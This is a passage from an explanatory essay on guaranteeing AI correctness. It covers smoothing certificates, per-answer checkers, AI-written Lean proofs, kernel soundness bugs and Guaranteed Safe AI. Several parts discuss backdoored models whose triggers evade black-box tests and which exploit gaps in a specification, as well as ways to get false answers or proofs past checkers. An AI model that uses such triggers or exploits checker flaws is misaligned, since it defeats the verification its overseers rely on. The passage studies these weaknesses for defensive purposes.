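The certificate applies to $g$, so an engineer who certifies $g$ and then deploys $f$ has no guarantee. Deploying $g$ requires classifying many noisy copies for every prediction. With 100 copies this took only 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer for 12% of the photographs. *Position* (2025), a paper on why certified robustness does not yet imply security, emphasises that the guarantee covers only changes added to the pixel values. Rotating a photograph slightly can change the pixel values by far more than the certified radius.

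Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing the risk would take many more noisy copies. But when all the copies agree, reducing the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number needed. The stronger argument for a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound is that it needs one run instead of thousands.

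Newer methods reduce the computation that smoothing requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times faster certification on ImageNet and a set of small photographs. The method calculates part of the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network, so unlike standard smoothing, it needs access to the network's internals.

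*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a classifier built on a language model, adding noise to numerical measurements of network traffic rather than to text. In every test, the smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack was higher than its certified accuracy. This only weakly supports the certificates, because the attacks were designed against a different model and the two percentages cover different sets of inputs.

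### Which premises could hold for a language model?

Engineers who design a system can build in most of these premises, though they sometimes have to accept lower accuracy or a narrower task. For an existing language model, someone would have to find the premise in the weights.

| Premise | How to build it in | What someone would have to find in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow change | Restrict how much each layer stretches distances, or average over noise | A useful limit on how much a small change to the text can change the answer |
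| Low degree | Use few layers and polynomial activations | A low-degree polynomial that the model computes exactly |
| Few states | Round the memory to a short list of values | A small set of states that captures everything the model retains from a prompt |
| The same step at every length | Choose the weights by hand or compile them from a program | An exact algorithm that the model follows at every step |

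The premise that a model's output changes slowly as its input changes is doubtful for text, even when the model works perfectly, because adding the word "not" should often reverse the answer. The other premises are more plausible for narrow skills, such as arithmetic, than for a whole model.

Black-box tests can miss a violation of these premises, just as they can miss a trigger. In a finite-state machine equivalent to the model, the five-token trigger described earlier would add about five states. A W-method suite that allowed for five extra states would detect the trigger, but only because it would include every sequence of six tokens, of which there are more than $10^{28}$. Linearity testing avoids this enumeration by accepting a result that holds for nearly every input and then correcting the rest, which is possible only because linear functions have so much structure.

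## Can each answer be checked instead of the model?

Nobody has shown that any of these premises holds for a whole language model. An engineer can do without them by checking each answer as it arrives instead of trying to prove that the model is right. A separate program does the checking, and users receive only the answers that pass.

### A guarantee that leaves out the model

The checker $V$ receives an input $x$, an answer $y$ and usually some supporting evidence $\pi$, which the model also has to produce. The checker is sound if

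$$\forall x,y,\pi:\; V(x,y,\pi)=\text{accept}\;\Rightarrow\; S(x,y).$$

In words, every answer the checker accepts meets the specification. This universal claim is about the checker, which can be a short program that people wrote and understand. The claim doesn't involve the network $f$, so it holds for a model of any size, including one with a planted backdoor. Nobody has to list the input space either, because the checker runs only on inputs that occur in use.

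Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60 is 12, and supplies the numbers −2 and 3 as evidence. The checker confirms that 12 divides both numbers and that

$$84\times(-2)+60\times3=12.$$

Any number that divides both 84 and 60 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 12. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 12. If the model had answered 6, no equation of this form could have supported that answer, because every such combination of 84 and 60 is a multiple of 12. The same argument works for every pair of positive whole numbers.

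Some checkers catch a wrong answer only with high probability. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. To check a claim that $AB = C$, a program can pick a random vector $v$ and compare $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$, which takes three million multiplications. If $C$ is wrong and the program draws each entry of $v$ from a billion values, the two sides agree with probability at most one in a billion. This bound holds whatever inputs users send, because the randomness comes from the checker's own draw, made after the answer arrives.

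*Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) pairs soundness with completeness, which here means that the party supplying the evidence can convince the checker of any true statement. Completeness guarantees that such evidence exists, but a particular model may not be able to find it.

### Ninety acceptances in a hundred

Coverage, the share of tasks on which the checker accepts an answer from the model, has to be measured. If an engineer draws 100 tasks at random from the deployment distribution and the checker accepts 90 answers, the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for coverage is 82.4% to 95.1%.

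| | Coverage | Correctness of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | between 82.4% and 95.1% of tasks | every answer meets the specification |
| Evidence | 100 random tasks, at 95% confidence | a proof that the checker is sound |
| If users' tasks change | could fall to zero | still holds |
| If somebody has planted a trigger | could fall to zero | still holds |

If no checker ran in service, a test in which 90 of 100 answers were right would give the same interval, but between 5% and 18% of the answers reaching users would be wrong, with nothing to mark them. With the checker, those tasks get no answer. A mathematician can accept that, but an aircraft would need a simpler system to fall back on.

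The model can also try again after a rejection. This is harmless if the checker is perfectly sound, though it may not help on hard tasks. But if the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000, a model that submits 1,000 bad answers has about a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### Training a model to prove its answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, 2024) studies how to train a model to supply evidence that its answers are correct. According to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), their definition requires the verifier to be sound against every possible prover, but measures the model's success in convincing the verifier as an average over an input distribution. The evidence can be a conversation in which the verifier asks questions.

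Their experiment used the greatest common divisor and the check above. They trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. Ordinary training made it right almost every time, but gave it no way to prove its answers. Training on examples of accepted evidence got about 60% of its answers accepted, and further training that rewarded acceptance raised this to 78%. The best method reached 96% by including in the training examples the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the divisor. Most of the rejected answers were correct, so the model's main weakness was in producing the evidence.

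This verifier was easy to write because the task has an exact definition. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train the verifier as well, which extends the idea to tasks for which nobody can write one. But a trained verifier is another network, so its soundness has to be tested. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses an off-the-shelf language model as the verifier. The model may miss a flawed argument when the subject is near the limit of its competence, so the paper claims no formal soundness and measures how well the model's verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. Human verifiers are imperfect too, since they tire.

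### Mathematics found by AI and checked in Lean

This arrangement has gone furthest in mathematics. Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing theorems and their proofs in a formal language. A small component called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but the result of the kernel's check doesn't depend on how the proof was found.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture had been open since 2008. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of a run, and that Lean accepted it. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis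 Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had already worked through it.

Other proofs are far too long for that second check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem that a team of AI agents wrote in a little under two weeks. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparison program confirmed that its statement of the theorem matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people rushed to run an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis through checkers when it appeared in November 2026.

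### Programs that come with proofs

The same method works for software. A person writes a formal specification, and a model writes the program together with a proof that it meets the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) collected 12,504 such specifications and tested off-the-shelf language models on them. The models produced a program with a valid proof for 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% of those in Verus and 27% of those in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in much of a proof, while in Lean the model must write more of it. These rates measure coverage, and they predate the models that proved the theorems above.

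Cryptographic code is well suited to such proofs. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes turning a published standard into a formal specification and the Rust code into a Lean model, then proving that the two agree, with help from AI agents. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes much the same process for other production code. Both rely on the translation from Rust being correct, as well as on Lean.

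The specification can be wrong too. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in libcrux, a verified cryptographic library. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers, and the third was in a correctness proof. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the library's developers at the time. A correct specification can also leave too much out. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. A model with a planted trigger could exploit such a gap by choosing the most harmful answer the specification allows.

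### Proving the wrong statement

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It does not exclude zero, so $0^3+0^3=0^3$ is a counterexample. That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement, but mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are dangerous.

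Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a faulty formal version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The faulty version requires only that the sum of the primes minus the target be zero, but in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. The primes 3 and 3 therefore meet the requirement for 20, because $6-20$ comes out as 0, and for every larger target. The proof passed all six kernel checks, but a separate audit found that the pair was wrong for 999,997 of 999,998 targets.

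Reading the statement usually exposes such a trick, but statements can be long. The Xena post describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The post also reports that for about 38 of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For one paper on a problem open since 1960, the code proves a corollary.

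Even when the Lean statement matches the intended theorem, the Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying text is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. Such a mismatch would matter to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument, but someone who only needs the theorem can rely on the Lean proof, provided the Lean statement is the right one.

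Checking a proof leaves open what the theorem means in practice. In November 2026 Anthropic published four Lean-checked papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of ML-KEM. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one describes a new quantum attack and the others support the security of lattice systems. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a note on the computer scientist Richard DeMillo's blog, objects that formal correctness doesn't make the Lean theorems equivalent to every published claim, or make the attack practical. The theorem about the attack concerns how the computation it requires grows as the systems get larger, so people had to estimate separately how much it would require against ML-KEM, the standard in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice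 Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, puts it far above $2^{1000}$ quantum operations even for the smallest version.

### When the checker is wrong

The guarantee also fails if the checker has a bug, as Lean's did in July 2026. Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof", published by Ramana Kumar, of the Collatz conjecture, which is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing an odd $N$ with $3N+1$ always leads to 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, so it could be made to accept a proof of any statement. An unrelated bug in a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, let the proof pass there too.

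Two checkers, like the paired flight programs, may not fail independently. Someone searching for a false proof that passes both will look for the rare case in which both fail. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had ported the affected code from the kernel.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) noted that other proof assistants have had such bugs, but knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. An AI system from OpenAI then found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker evidently helps, though nobody can quantify how much.

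A stronger remedy is to verify the checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's own code, assuming that a standard kind of set theory is consistent. It doesn't rule out compiler bugs, so Breitner also had AI translate the checker into Rust, which uses a different compiler. Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof.

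Even if the kernel is perfect, bugs elsewhere in Lean can mislead users. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a bug in its text-handling code, which is outside the kernel. So far these exploits have come from people looking for them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

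### From answers to effects in the world

Lean has no theorem to check when someone asks whether to change jobs or tells an agent to run a business for a month. Checking each step of a long-running action separately isn't enough either. In the aircraft example, every advisory looked reasonable, but the sequence ended in a collision.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend specifications to such effects. Their scheme has three parts:

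- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The proof may bound a probability, for example by showing that the chance of harm is at most $\varepsilon$. The aircraft proofs were a small example of this approach, and their world model assumed that the pilot obeys instantly and the intruder flies straight.

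The main objection is to the world model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof is about symbols, and that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems far too complicated to model accurately enough for the proof to carry over to reality. A simple inequality shows how much accuracy that would take. If the world model's probability for any outcome can be wrong by up to $\delta$, the proof only guarantees that

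$$\Pr[\text{harm}]\le\varepsilon+\delta.$$

Proving that $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion achieves little if $\delta$ is 1%. We have to measure $\delta$ by observing the world, and showing that an error is as rare as one in a billion takes billions of trials.

The proposal allows for uncertainty. A world model can cover a range of possibilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them, so nobody needs to know which is true. A wider range is more likely to include the truth but leaves fewer actions that anyone can prove acceptable. Plenty of actions may remain for a machine with a narrow job and well-understood physics. But if an assistant advises millions of people, the range would have to include how they might react, and nobody knows how to write that down.
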